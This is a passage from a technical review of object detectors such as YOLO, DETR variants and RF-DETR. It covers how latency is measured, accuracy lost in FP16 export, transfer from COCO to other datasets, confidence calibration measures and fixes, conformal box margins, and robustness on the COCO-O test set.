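Pausing for 200 ms between images makes single-image latency reproducible, but many users need to know how fast a detector runs without breaks, for example on continuous video. Robinson and colleagues say that their method doesn't measure sustained throughput.

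They also point out that YOLO papers often leave NMS out of their latency figures. When they included it, the medium YOLOv11 took 5.2 ms instead of the published 4.7 ms.

Counting arithmetic operations is no substitute for timing a model. Robinson and colleagues counted 31.8 GFLOPs for the small LW-DETR, while the LW-DETR paper reported 16.6, probably because it counted a multiplication and an addition as one operation. *EdgeCrafter* notes that some small devices and their software run convolutions more efficiently than transformers, so neither operation count nor model size reliably predicts speed. Speed can also vary greatly with hardware. The extra-large YOLO26 takes 11.8 ms on a T4 and 526 ms on an Intel server processor, where only the smallest version, at 39 ms, comes close to video speed.

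### Number formats and failed conversions

Networks usually train with 32-bit numbers (FP32). Many run in FP16, which uses 16 bits, because it takes half the memory and is faster. But FP16 is less precise, with only about three significant digits, and it can't represent numbers above 65,504.

To reach a GPU in this form, a detector typically goes through two conversions. PyTorch exports it to ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and TensorRT compiles the ONNX file for the GPU. Robinson and colleagues measured accuracy and speed on the converted files of six medium-sized detectors:

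| Detector | Published AP | AP, FP32 | AP, FP16 | Latency, FP32 (ms) | Latency, FP16 (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 50.2 | 49.3 | 47.3 | 14.8 | 5.4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51.5 | 49.7 | 48.3 | 18.7 | 5.2 |
| RT-DETR (ResNet-18) | 49.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 12.2 | 4.4 |
| LW-DETR | 52.5 | 52.6 | 52.6 | 26.8 | 4.4 |
| D-FINE, usual export | 55.1 | 55.1 | 0.5 | 13.9 | 5.4 |
| D-FINE, corrected export | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 5.4 |
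| RF-DETR | none earlier | 54.8 | 54.7 | 20.5 | 4.4 |

With the usual export settings, D-FINE's AP fell to 0.5, meaning it detected almost nothing correctly. Exporting the model with opset 17, a version of ONNX's set of operations, restored the AP to 55.0 without retraining, so the problem was in the conversion and not the trained weights.

The common way of reporting results would have hidden this failure. According to *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection* (2026), papers on efficient detectors frequently measure latency on the FP16 version in TensorRT and accuracy on the FP32 version in PyTorch. For D-FINE, this would give 55.1 AP at 5.4 ms. Both measurements are correct, but the file that ran in 5.4 ms was useless. Only measuring AP on the converted file shows whether the faster version is also accurate.

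Running the file on a few photographs would reveal a collapse to 0.5, but the losses for YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 are harder to spot. Conversion to FP16 lowered their scores by 2.0 and 1.4 points, on top of losses already present in FP32. Robinson and colleagues think the FP32 losses arose because the official evaluation uses a different form of NMS from the deployed model. Their confidence threshold of 0.01 may also have contributed, since the same threshold lowered YOLOv8's score by half a point in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

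Other networks have also had trouble with FP16. Two of the backbones that Robinson and colleagues tried in RF-DETR, SigLIPv2 and the one from the segmentation model SAM2, performed poorly in FP16. For these two they paired FP32 accuracy with FP16 latency, the practice they criticise, and labelled the result an upper bound. *Detect Anything in Real Time* (2026) describes a similar problem with SAM3, SAM2's successor, whose backbone exported correctly to FP16 only after its sequence of operations was restructured. RT-DETR, LW-DETR and RF-DETR lost 0.1 points or less in FP16, so the problem is not general to detection transformers.

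Converting a model can change which part of the network runs. Ultralytics offers 19 export formats for YOLO26, and some lack an operation that the NMS-free branch needs to pick its highest scores. Jocher and colleagues explain that, for those formats, the export automatically switches to the branch that requires NMS. A team that tested the NMS-free model in PyTorch could therefore ship a detector with different outputs and latency, and two extra thresholds to set.

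### Do COCO gains carry over to other data?

Most users fine-tune a detector on their own images, which may be X-rays, satellite photographs or pictures of parts on a conveyor belt. RF100-VL is a benchmark for this situation, with 100 separate datasets that differ widely in the number of images, classes and objects. A detector trains on each one, and its score is the average over all of them. Roboflow is behind both RF100-VL and RF-DETR. These are the results of Robinson and colleagues:

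| Detector | COCO AP | RF100-VL AP | RF100-VL AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11, medium | 48.3 | 57.0 | 82.5 |
| RT-DETR, ResNet-18 | 49.0 | 59.6 | 85.7 |
| LW-DETR, medium | 52.6 | 59.8 | 86.8 |
| D-FINE, medium | 55.0 | 60.6 | 85.5 |
| RF-DETR, medium | 54.7 | 61.7 | 88.0 |
| RT-DETR, ResNet-50 | 55.0 | 61.7 | 87.7 |
| D-FINE, large | 57.2 | 61.6 | 86.4 |
| RF-DETR, large | 56.5 | 62.0 | 88.1 |

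Detectors that score higher on COCO tend to score higher on RF100-VL too, but by much less. Going from the smallest YOLOv8 to the largest raises AP by 15.3 points on COCO and 1.5 on RF100-VL. Going from the smallest RF-DETR to 2x-large, the second largest, raises it by 12.1 points on COCO and 5.5 on RF100-VL. Someone choosing a detector for their own small dataset should therefore expect only a fraction of any improvement measured on COCO.

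Robinson and colleagues argue that recent detectors are over-tuned to COCO. Researchers usually choose their settings on COCO's 5,000 validation images and then report the score on the same images, so some of the gain may be specific to those images. Training recipes can also be specific to one dataset. For example, flipping images upside down adds variety but could teach a self-driving car's detector to report people in puddle reflections.

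Their main example is D-FINE, which builds on RT-DETR and whose settings were tuned extensively on COCO's validation images. The results only partly support their summary that D-FINE "underperforms RT-DETR" on RF100-VL. D-FINE has a lower AP50 at all three sizes they compared, but on overall AP it trails only at the large size, by 0.1 points, and leads by 1.0 and 1.2 points at the other two. At the stricter IoU threshold of 0.75, it leads at every size, which fits a design that aims at more exact boxes. Its overall AP lead does shrink a great deal, from 6.0 points on COCO to 1.0 on RF100-VL for the medium size.

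RF-DETR's configurations also come from a search on COCO's validation images, so the same objection applies to its COCO scores. To check how much this matters, Robinson and colleagues took the configurations they had chosen on COCO and trained them on the RF100-VL datasets without a new search. From the nano to the large size, these models scored between 0.7 points lower and 0.2 points higher than models with configurations chosen for each dataset. The medium model scored 61.2, still ahead of LW-DETR and D-FINE, so RF-DETR's advantage does not depend on a search tailored to each dataset.

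The 2x-large RF-DETR also outscored GroundingDINO, a detector pretrained to find objects from text descriptions, by 63.3 to 62.3 after both were fine-tuned on RF100-VL. An extra round of fine-tuning raised RF-DETR's score to 63.5. Roboflow describes its model as 20 times as fast (15.6 ms against 310 ms), but some of that difference comes from the software, because RF-DETR ran in TensorRT and GroundingDINO in ordinary PyTorch.

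In a small test from outside the two companies, *Container damage detection using advanced computer vision model*, Kumar (2025) fine-tuned YOLOv11, YOLOv12 and RF-DETR to find damage on shipping containers. Both YOLO models reached an AP50 of 81.9, and RF-DETR reached 77.7. But on three further photographs of badly burnt or bent containers, RF-DETR found more of the damage, including on a burnt container where YOLOv11 found none. The dataset has only 278 images, 19 of them for testing, so a few boxes could reverse the AP50 ranking.

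## Which confidence scores can be trusted

For each image, a detection transformer outputs 100 to 900 boxes with confidence scores, although a typical COCO image contains about seven objects. The user, or the program that acts on the detections, must then choose which boxes to use. One common rule keeps every box whose score exceeds a threshold. Another, top-k selection, keeps a fixed number of boxes with the highest scores. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024) lists common settings, which differ widely. DETR's official demo uses a threshold of 0.7, and many studies of confidence scores use 0.3. The published code for Deformable DETR keeps the top 100 of 300 boxes, and the code for DINO keeps the top 300 of 900.

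The long lists come from tuning for AP. Carion and colleagues gained 2 AP points by reporting a real class even where DETR predicts "no object", so DETR outputs 100 boxes for every image. On COCO's 5,000 validation images, that is 500,000 detections for about 37,000 objects, so at least 463,000 of them are wrong. These errors barely lower AP because nearly all of them rank at the bottom of the list. Anyone who needs a usable list of objects has to choose a cutoff, and AP doesn't help choose it.

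### How to measure calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which later work traces to *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020). It sorts the detections into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the bin's precision:

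$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{precision}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $B$ is the number of bins, $n_b$ is the number of detections in bin $b$, and $n$ is the total. A detection is correct if its class is right and its IoU with the real object reaches a threshold, usually 0.5 or 0.75. Suppose a detector makes 400 detections on images that contain 200 objects:

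| Average score | Detections | Correct | Precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 200 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The D-ECE is 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.1375, which papers would report as 13.8. This detector is overconfident in its lower two bins.

D-ECE treats a box that barely reaches the IoU threshold the same as a perfect one. The localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE) compares the score with the precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct detections. If the correct boxes in the first bin have an average IoU of 0.8, the target is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the gap grows from 0 to 0.19. When LaECE is low, a high score indicates both the right class and an accurate box.

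Both measures can hide errors that cancel out. A detector might be overconfident at the edges of the image and underconfident in the middle, with no gap on average. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* therefore bins detections by the position and size of the box as well as by confidence. Using five bins each for confidence, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height gives 3,125 bins, so filling most of them takes a large dataset.

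*Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which studies the detection of tiny people in infrared drone images, argues that IoU is unsuitable for judging such small boxes and that training on labels based on it corrupts the confidence scores. It replaces IoU with a measure of box distance that doesn't depend on the object's size.

### One informative score per object

Park and colleagues examined four detection transformers trained on COCO: Deformable DETR, DINO, UP-DETR (a DETR with a pretrained transformer) and Cal-DETR (trained for better calibration). They chose settings on 1,000 COCO validation images and tested on the other 4,000, on 500 Cityscapes street scenes, and on the same 500 scenes with simulated fog (Foggy Cityscapes). They ran the Hungarian algorithm on each trained detector's predictions and the annotations to separate the predictions that match a real object from the rest.

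The scores of the matched predictions covered the full range from 0 to 1. The unmatched predictions had scores clustered near 0, as expected, since the loss labels them "no object". But many of them still had accurate boxes.

Park and colleagues explain why unmatched predictions can have accurate boxes even though the loss doesn't directly correct them. Any prediction near an object may be matched in some training step, and a badly placed box would then add a large box loss, so predicting a good box gives a lower loss on average. They also applied the final output network to every decoder layer to see how the predictions changed. In the first layer, several predictions on one object often had similar scores. By the last layer, one score had usually risen and the others had dropped towards 0. On difficult images, the leading score rose less, and the others stayed slightly higher.

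They also derived what score would minimise the loss. If a prediction has a probability $P$ of getting the match with an object, the best total probability for the real classes is:

$$p_{\text{fg}} = \frac{P}{P + w\,(1 - P)}$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the "no object" terms in the loss, which is 0.1 in the original DETR. If the match is certain, $P$ is 1 for one prediction and 0 for the others, and the best scores are the same. The matched prediction's class probabilities can then reflect any doubt about the class. Park and colleagues call the prediction perfectly calibrated in this case.

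When the match is uncertain, the reduced weight pushes predictions towards overconfidence. With $w = 0.1$, the best score under the formula is 0.91 for a prediction that gets the match half of the time and 0.53 for one that gets it a tenth of the time. With $w = 1$, the best scores would be 0.5 and 0.1. The formula applies to detectors with a "no object" class, so it is only a guide for Deformable DETR, Cal-DETR and DINO, which use focal loss and have no such class.

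The derivation also assumes that objects don't compete for predictions. To see what happens when they do, Park and colleagues made images of two people, two dogs, or a person and a dog, with increasing overlap. When the two were easy to tell apart, even with some overlap, DETR gave each a single confident prediction. When they overlapped heavily, it output several predictions with middling scores. A fixed threshold is therefore most likely to let duplicates through or drop real objects in crowded scenes.

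A low-scoring box may be the detector's best guess about something ambiguous, such as a person on a billboard, or it may be a spare box on a pedestrian whom the detector has recognised with confidence. Park and colleagues warn that a self-driving car could misjudge the risk in the second case. But the output also contains the confident detection of the same pedestrian, so the danger arises mainly when a later step, such as a tracker, uses the spare box and its score instead.

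### Why the usual measures can't set the threshold

Park and colleagues varied the confidence threshold from 0 to 1 and recorded which value gave the best result on each measure. AP was highest near 0, where the detector keeps all its predictions, while the calibration errors D-ECE and LaECE were lowest near 1, where it discards almost all of them.

In the example with 400 detections, dropping the 200 with scores around 0.30 lowers the D-ECE from 13.8 to 7.5. Dropping those around 0.60 as well lowers it to 0, a perfect result, but the detector now finds only 95 of the 200 objects. D-ECE averages over only the remaining detections, so missed objects don't increase it.

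Keeping every box can also make D-ECE misleadingly low. At about seven objects per image, the 200 objects would come from roughly 29 images, for which a detector with 300 queries would output over 8,000 further boxes. If 8,000 such boxes have an average score of 0.01 and none is correct, they lower the D-ECE from 13.8 to 1.6 without changing the useful detections. A D-ECE therefore can't be interpreted without its score threshold, and comparing two detectors at the same threshold is unfair if their scores are on different scales.

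A third kind of measure, localisation recall precision, did score best at a moderate threshold in these tests. It measures missed objects, false detections and poorly placed boxes but not the confidence scores themselves, so it can't show whether those scores are reliable.

### Object-level calibration error

The alternative that Park and colleagues propose, the object-level calibration error (OCE), averages over real objects instead of detections. For each object, it takes every prediction that the user has kept and whose IoU with the object is at least $\tau$, and averages their class probabilities. It then compares the average $\bar{p}(c)$ with the right answer:

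$$\text{error for one object} = \sum_{c} \left(\mathbb{1}_{\{c = c^*\}} - \bar{p}(c)\right)^2$$

Here $c^*$ is the object's true class, so the target is 1 for that class and 0 for the others. If no prediction overlaps the object, the error is 1. The OCE averages this error over all objects and combines the results for $\tau = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.75$.

Take a horse with two well-placed predictions. Prediction A gives "horse" 0.9 and "cow" 0.1. Prediction B is a spare with "horse" at 0.1 and "no object" at 0.9. The threshold determines the error:

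| Threshold | Predictions kept | Average for "horse" | Average for "cow" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A and B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50² + 0.05² = 0.25 |
| 0.30 | A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02 |
| 0.95 | none | – | – | 1 |

The OCE is therefore high at both extremes and lowest in between. These are the best confidence thresholds that Park and colleagues found on the images set aside for choosing settings, with the resulting OCE on the test images in brackets:

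| Detector | COCO | Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP-DETR | 0.35 (0.276) | 0.45 (0.313) | 0.40 (0.387) |
| Deformable DETR | 0.20 (0.450) | 0.30 (0.430) | 0.30 (0.488) |
| Cal-DETR | 0.25 (0.416) | 0.30 (0.413) | 0.30 (0.469) |
| DINO | 0.25 (0.436) | 0.35 (0.402) | 0.30 (0.458) |

The best threshold for Cal-DETR is close to the usual 0.3. For UP-DETR, the paper reports a best threshold of about 0.5 in its text but 0.35 to 0.45 in its detailed results. Both are higher than the best thresholds for the other detectors, so a fixed threshold of 0.3 is not safe for every detector. The best threshold for each of the four detectors also differs between COCO and the street scenes.

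A confidence threshold worked better than the alternatives in every case. The best top-k setting was 20 boxes per image, far fewer than the 100 to 300 in the published code, with an OCE of 0.358 to 0.485 on COCO. A fixed number of boxes fits poorly when one image contains two objects and the next contains thirty. NMS without a threshold was worse than top-k for three of the four detectors on COCO and equal to it for UP-DETR, because NMS left far more unmatched predictions than matched ones.

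The definition leaves out detections that overlap no real object, such as a confident "person" box on an empty stretch of road. The threshold with the lowest OCE could therefore be too low for a user who needs to avoid false alarms.

This gap may also explain why UP-DETR ranks so differently on OCE and D-ECE. By OCE, it is the best of the four detectors on COCO. By the D-ECE results in *Cal-DETR* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023), it is by far the worst, at 25.5 against 12.8 for Deformable DETR and 15.5 for DINO. Park and colleagues report that the two measures agree, with correlations across six detectors of 0.79 on COCO and at least 0.97 on the street scenes. But they calculated these only on matched predictions. Most of those have accurate boxes, so both measures mainly reward high scores, and an overconfident detector would do well on both. OCE is useful for choosing a threshold for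 one detector, but the evidence that it ranks different detectors correctly is weaker.

### A reliability score for the whole image

Sometimes the question is whether to trust the detector on an image at all, for example when a company labels photographs automatically and wants people to check the doubtful ones. Park and colleagues estimate this from the contrast between the kept and discarded predictions:

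$$\text{image score} = \text{Conf}^+ - \lambda\,\text{Conf}^-$$

$\text{Conf}^+$ is the average score of the predictions above the threshold, $\text{Conf}^-$ is the average score of the rest, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor, which worked best between 5 and 10. Suppose the averages are 0.80 and 0.01 on an easy image and 0.70 and 0.05 on a hard one. With $\lambda = 5$, the image scores are $0.80 - 5 \times 0.01 = 0.75$ and $0.70 - 5 \times 0.05 = 0.45$. They differ by 0.30, while the averages of the kept predictions differ by only 0.10. The discarded predictions help separate the two images because their scores tend to be higher on hard images.

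To test the score, Park and colleagues calculated AP separately for each image and measured its correlation with the image score. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. The table gives the range over the four detectors:

| Image score | COCO | Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the top 100 predictions | −0.62 to −0.58 | −0.41 to −0.37 | −0.27 to −0.23 |
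| Average of predictions above 0.3 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.23 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.26 |
| Contrast, with the threshold from OCE | 0.59 to 0.66 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.35 |
| Contrast, with true matches from the annotations | 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.66 | 0.61 to 0.67 |

Averaging the top 100 scores is misleading because a higher average goes with a lower AP. Most of those 100 predictions are unmatched, so they raise the average on confusing images. The contrast score is the best practical option on every dataset.

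The score is still only a rough guide. A correlation of 0.6 accounts for about 36% of the variation in AP between images, and a correlation of 0.3 for only 9%. The score is therefore least informative in fog, where a warning would be most useful. The last row shows that the predictions contain more information, but using it requires knowing which ones match a real object. That row is an upper bound, not a realistic goal, because it relies on annotations, which also reveal how many objects the detector missed.

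### Correcting the scores

The simplest remedy is post-hoc calibration, which adjusts the scores without changing the detector. It needs annotated images that the detector did not train on. Temperature scaling divides every logit, the raw value that the network converts into a probability, by one number. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases and maps each score to the precision observed at that score. In the example with 400 detections, it would turn 0.30 into 0.10 and 0.60 into 0.45, and leave 0.95 as it is. The order of the detections stays the same apart from ties, so AP barely changes. But both methods give detections with the same score the same corrected score, so they can't distinguish a doubtful object from a spare box.

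Cal-DETR, the method of Munir and colleagues, changes the training instead. It has two parts:

1. Each of the six decoder layers produces a logit for every class. Cal-DETR calculates the variance $u$ of these six values and multiplies the final logit by $1 - \tanh(u)$. If the layers agree, the factor is close to 1. If the final logit is 2 and the variance is 0.25, the logit drops to 1.51 and the score from 0.88 to 0.82.
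2. An additional loss mixes the logits of each matched prediction with the average of all matched predictions in a ratio of 9 to 1, and softens the target label to match. Training then no longer rewards complete certainty.

The first part also raises low scores, since shrinking a logit of −2 to −1.51 turns 0.12 into 0.18. Disagreement between layers therefore moves a score towards 0.5 from either side. On COCO, the first part alone lowered Deformable DETR's D-ECE from 12.8 to 11.0, the second alone lowered it to 9.5, and the two together to 8.4. AP rose slightly, from 44.0 to 44.4. The table compares D-ECE for three detectors, on ordinary COCO images and on copies with random corruptions such as noise and blur:

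| Detector | COCO | COCO, with Cal-DETR | Corrupted | Corrupted, with Cal-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 12.8 | 8.4 | 10.8 | 8.9 |
| DINO | 15.5 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| UP-DETR | 25.5 | 23.9 | 27.5 | 25.5 |

Two of the detectors have a lower D-ECE on the corrupted images, although Deformable DETR's AP there is only 23.9. Good calibration therefore doesn't guarantee good detection. In a second set of tests, Munir and colleagues trained Deformable DETR on Cityscapes. Cal-DETR lowered its D-ECE from 13.8 to 8.4 there and from 19.5 to 11.9 in simulated fog, but only from 11.7 to 11.4 on BDD100K, another street-scene dataset. Munir and colleagues expect the method to struggle when some classes are much rarer than others.

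Munir and colleagues also report that temperature scaling worsened Deformable DETR's D-ECE on COCO from 12.8 to 14.2, but they had chosen the temperature on images from a different dataset, Objects365. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues later repeated such comparisons with a stricter procedure and reached the opposite conclusion. According to *Correctness Metric Matters*, they found that isotonic regression beat Cal-DETR on COCO by more than 7 points of D-ECE. They also criticised earlier evaluations for comparing different sets of detections, being sensitive to the threshold, and ignoring missed objects. Anyone with a few hundred annotated images from the intended setting should probably try isotonic regression before retraining a detector.

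### Ensembles

A confidence score describes the class, so a detection can have a high score for "truck" even when the position of the truck's edges is uncertain. Ensembles estimate uncertainty about both class and location by making several predictions and measuring how much they differ. A deep ensemble consists of several copies of the network trained from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network several times, with a different random part switched off each time. Both methods multiply the running time, and a deep ensemble also multiplies the memory needed.

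*GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the extra query groups that Group DETR discards after training. Each group produces a complete set of detections in the same pass, so with five groups, a pedestrian may get five boxes. The method clusters overlapping boxes of the same class, averages each cluster, and uses the spread in each side's position as that side's uncertainty. For example, a person half hidden by a truck door gets a wide margin of uncertainty.

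In tests on Cityscapes, Foggy Cityscapes and COCO, GroupEnsemble performed about as well as Monte Carlo dropout. Combining the two beat deep ensembles on several measures and took much less computation. All the groups in GroupEnsemble share the same backbone, encoder and decoder weights, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

Ensembles did worse in a harder setting. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that predict three-dimensional boxes on nuScenes, a driving dataset with ten object classes. A deep ensemble of six models raised the D-ECE of a camera-based DETR-type detector from 8.6 to 9.1 and lowered its AP from 38.3 to 33.2. Monte Carlo dropout raised the D-ECE to 9.5. Traffic cones and barriers often stand close together, and the clustering step merged boxes that belonged to different objects.

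### Scores for unfamiliar images

Post-hoc calibration learns its correction from one set of images and applies it to all later ones. When conditions change, the correction may no longer fit. Beemelmanns and colleagues let the correction depend on how familiar each prediction looks:

1. They run the detector on its training images and collect the final decoder vector, 256 numbers long, of every prediction that matches a real object.
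2. For each class, they fit a model of how densely these vectors fill each region of the 256-dimensional space.
3. For a new prediction, they calculate the density at its vector and express it as $z$, the number of standard deviations above or below the average on the calibration images.
4. They use $z$ to adjust the correction. For temperature scaling, the temperature becomes $T\,(1 + \gamma \tanh(s z))$, where the calibration images determine $s$ and $\gamma$ limits the size of the adjustment.

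Suppose $T$ is 1.5, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and $s$ is −1. A logit of 2 normally becomes a score of 0.79. If the vector lies in a sparse region, with $z = -2$, the temperature rises to 2.22 and the score drops to 0.71.

Beemelmanns and colleagues tested a camera-based detector called PETR and a similar one that uses laser scans (LiDAR). They used 40% of the nuScenes validation set for calibration and the rest for testing. To simulate distribution shift, they added ten types of corruption, such as snow, at three levels of severity. In a separate test, they trained and calibrated on scenes from Boston and tested on scenes from Singapore. The D-ECE results are for a separate isotonic regression for each class. In nuScenes, a detection is correct if its centre is close enough to the real object's centre, so these results are not comparable with those for COCO.

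| Correction | Camera | Camera, corrupted | Camera, Boston to Singapore | LiDAR | LiDAR, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 10.1 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.0 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression with density | 3.0 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Ordinary isotonic regression is much better than no correction, even on corrupted images, where its error more than doubles. Adding density helps very little under corruption but removes almost a third of the remaining error in the move to Singapore. The benefit is clearer on LaECE, where density lowers the camera detector's error under corruption from 24.3 to 22.2.

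Calibrating each class separately mattered more than density. On ordinary images, the camera detector's D-ECE was 7.5 with one isotonic regression for all classes and 3.0 with one per class. Under corruption, the single regression gave 12.0, barely below the uncorrected 13.0. Cal-DETR did not help either detector much in this study. Its D-ECE was 9.3 for the camera detector, which is worse than no correction, and 15.5 for the LiDAR detector. Beemelmanns and colleagues note that Cal-DETR was designed for two-dimensional detection on COCO, not for the severe class imbalance of nuScenes.

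A simpler density model takes 0.6 ms for 300 predictions on an A100 GPU, compared with 9 ms for the version in the table, and gives nearly the same D-ECE under corruption (7.4 instead of 7.2 for the camera).

### Boxes with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction adds a safety margin to each box, rather than correcting its score, so that the enlarged box contains the whole object at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. It can be used with any detector, even one with poor scores.

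The margin is calculated from the detector's errors on annotated calibration images. Suppose the detector has found 199 objects in these images. The left-side error for each object is the number of pixels by which the real object extends beyond the predicted left edge. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that splitting the 10% allowance for failure equally among the four sides gives a 90% guarantee for the whole box, so each side's margin must be large enough 97.5% of the time. The left margin is the 195th smallest of the 199 errors, because 0.975 × (199 + 1) = 195. If that error is 6 pixels, every new box is extended 6 pixels to the left. The margins for the other three sides are calculated the same way.

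*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) tested a conformal correction on images of railway signals, with a target of 90% of predicted boxes containing the whole signal. Before the correction, only 10.6% did. A box that is one pixel too narrow counts as a failure, so this low figure doesn't mean that the detector was bad. Adding a fixed margin in pixels raised the share to 92.1%, and adding a margin proportional to the box's size raised it to 89.4%. The second figure is slightly below the target because the guarantee is for the average over many repetitions, not for each test set.

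The guarantee covers only objects that the detector has found. If it finds 70% of the signals and the margins are large enough for 90% of those, the enlarged boxes contain 63% of all signals. The guarantee is also an average over all classes. If 90% of the objects are people and 10% are trains, the margins could cover 95% of the people but only 45% of the trains and still reach 90% overall. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) avoids this by calculating margins separately for each class, which requires enough calibration examples of every class.

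If each class has its own margin, the detector may apply the wrong one when it misclassifies an object. The remedy is to predict a set of classes, such as "horse or cow", that contains the right one at a chosen rate, and to use the largest margin in the set. According to *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, a confident detector has small sets and therefore tighter boxes, so poor class predictions make the boxes looser but not less safe. Users who can accept a slightly cropped object can instead use conformal risk control. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) describes this method as guaranteeing that the boxes cover a chosen share of the object's pixels, rather than containing every object whole.

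All these guarantees assume that the calibration images and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the combined collection would have been equally likely. Random photographs from the same cameras under the same conditions satisfy this. If the calibration images were taken in clear weather and the new ones in fog, the margins are not guaranteed to hold for the new images.

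## Degraded and unfamiliar images

Fog is one example of distribution shift, a difference between the images a detector was trained on and those it is used on. Some shifts degrade the image, as noise and blur do, while others change its style, as in a cartoon of a dog. In image classification, the evidence was mixed on whether transformers withstand shifted images better than convolutional networks. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COCO-O*, describe the field's general conclusion as being that they do. However, Zou, Zhang and Wijaya (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images*, cite four studies that reported this advantage and four that reported transformers to be equally vulnerable.

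The expectation also doesn't carry over directly to detectors. A transformer classifier processes the image without a convolutional network, but the original DETR puts its transformer behind a convolutional ResNet. An unfamiliar texture therefore passes through the same kind of backbone that Faster R-CNN uses before the encoder receives any features.

### COCO-O

Mao and colleagues built a test set of 6,782 images, with 26,624 labelled objects, that show COCO's 80 classes but look unlike most COCO photographs. They found the images by searching the internet for combinations of words such as "cartoon + dog + car". The set covers six styles, which are paintings, cartoons, sketches, tattoos, handmade objects such as toys and origami, and photographs taken in rain, snow or fog. They then tested more than 100 detectors on these images.

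Detectors with a higher AP on COCO usually have a higher AP on COCO-O too, so the raw score partly reflects how good a detector is in general. To separate the two, Mao and colleagues fitted a line through the results of 11 classic detectors and found a slope of 0.45. A detector's effective robustness (ER) is its score on the shifted images minus the score that this line predicts:

$$\text{ER} = \text{AP}_{\text{COCO-O}} - 0.45 \times \text{AP}_{\text{COCO}}$$

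DETR has an AP of 42.0 on COCO, so the formula predicts 0.45 × 42.0 = 18.9 on COCO-O. Its real score is 17.1, which gives an effective robustness of −1.8. Faster R-CNN has 37.4 on COCO and a predicted 16.8 on COCO-O. Its real score is 16.4, so its effective robustness is −0.4. DETR loses more than its COCO accuracy would predict, but it is still 0.7 points ahead of Faster R-CNN on COCO-O. The table shows the AP of three detectors, all with a ResNet-50 backbone, on each style:

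| Images | Faster R-CNN | DETR | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 37.4 | 42.0 | 44.5 |
| Bad weather | 25.1 | 30.0 | 30.2 |
| Paintings | 23.3 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Handmade objects | 16.3 | 15.7 | 18.6 |
| Cartoons | 13.9 | 12.3 | 15.1 |
| Tattoos | 10.1 | 11.6 | 10.6 |
| Sketches | 9.8 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
| Average of the six styles | 16.4 | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| Effective robustness | −0.4 | −1.8 | −1.5 |

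DETR retains more of its COCO score than Faster R-CNN on photographs in bad weather, but less on drawings. In bad weather it keeps 71%, compared with 67% for Faster R-CNN. On cartoons it keeps 29%, compared with 37%, and on sketches 21%, compared with 26%.

Mao and colleagues also displayed all detections with a score above 0.5 on some sample images. Faster R-CNN missed most of the objects. DETR found more, but some of its boxes had the wrong class or were in meaningless places.

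### Matching, queries and training length

Mao and colleagues suspect that DETR's weakness comes from two parts of its design, one-to-one matching and learned object queries. Both may depend heavily on the training data, whereas anchors and hand-written assignment rules could carry over better to new images. They did not test this idea and describe the cause as unsolved.

Some of their own results show that one-to-one matching and learned queries don't always make a detector fragile. Sparse R-CNN also uses one-to-one matching and learned starting boxes, but its effective robustness is +0.4, better than Faster R-CNN's. YOLOS is an even closer comparison, since it feeds learned query vectors into a plain vision transformer and trains with DETR's kind of matching. Its larger version has the same COCO score as DETR, 42.0, but reaches 20.0 on COCO-O, for an effective robustness of +1.1. The smaller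 version's effective robustness is −0.8.

Still, DETR is less robust than VarifocalNet and DyHead, which need NMS and use the same ResNet-50 backbone. They score close to DETR on COCO (41.6 and 42.5) but about two points higher on COCO-O (18.8 and 19.3). However, changing an ordinary detector can reduce robustness by as much. Faster R-CNN's effective robustness drops to −2.0 with NAS-FPN, a more elaborate feature pyramid. Mao and colleagues' claim that detection transformers generalise worst is therefore too strong, even based on the results in their own tables.

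The training recipes also differ. DETR trained for 500 epochs, while the Faster R-CNN in this comparison is the plain version, not the strengthened one. When Mao and colleagues trained detectors for longer, COCO AP rose but robustness showed no upward trend. They suggest that some of the extra AP may come from overfitting to COCO.

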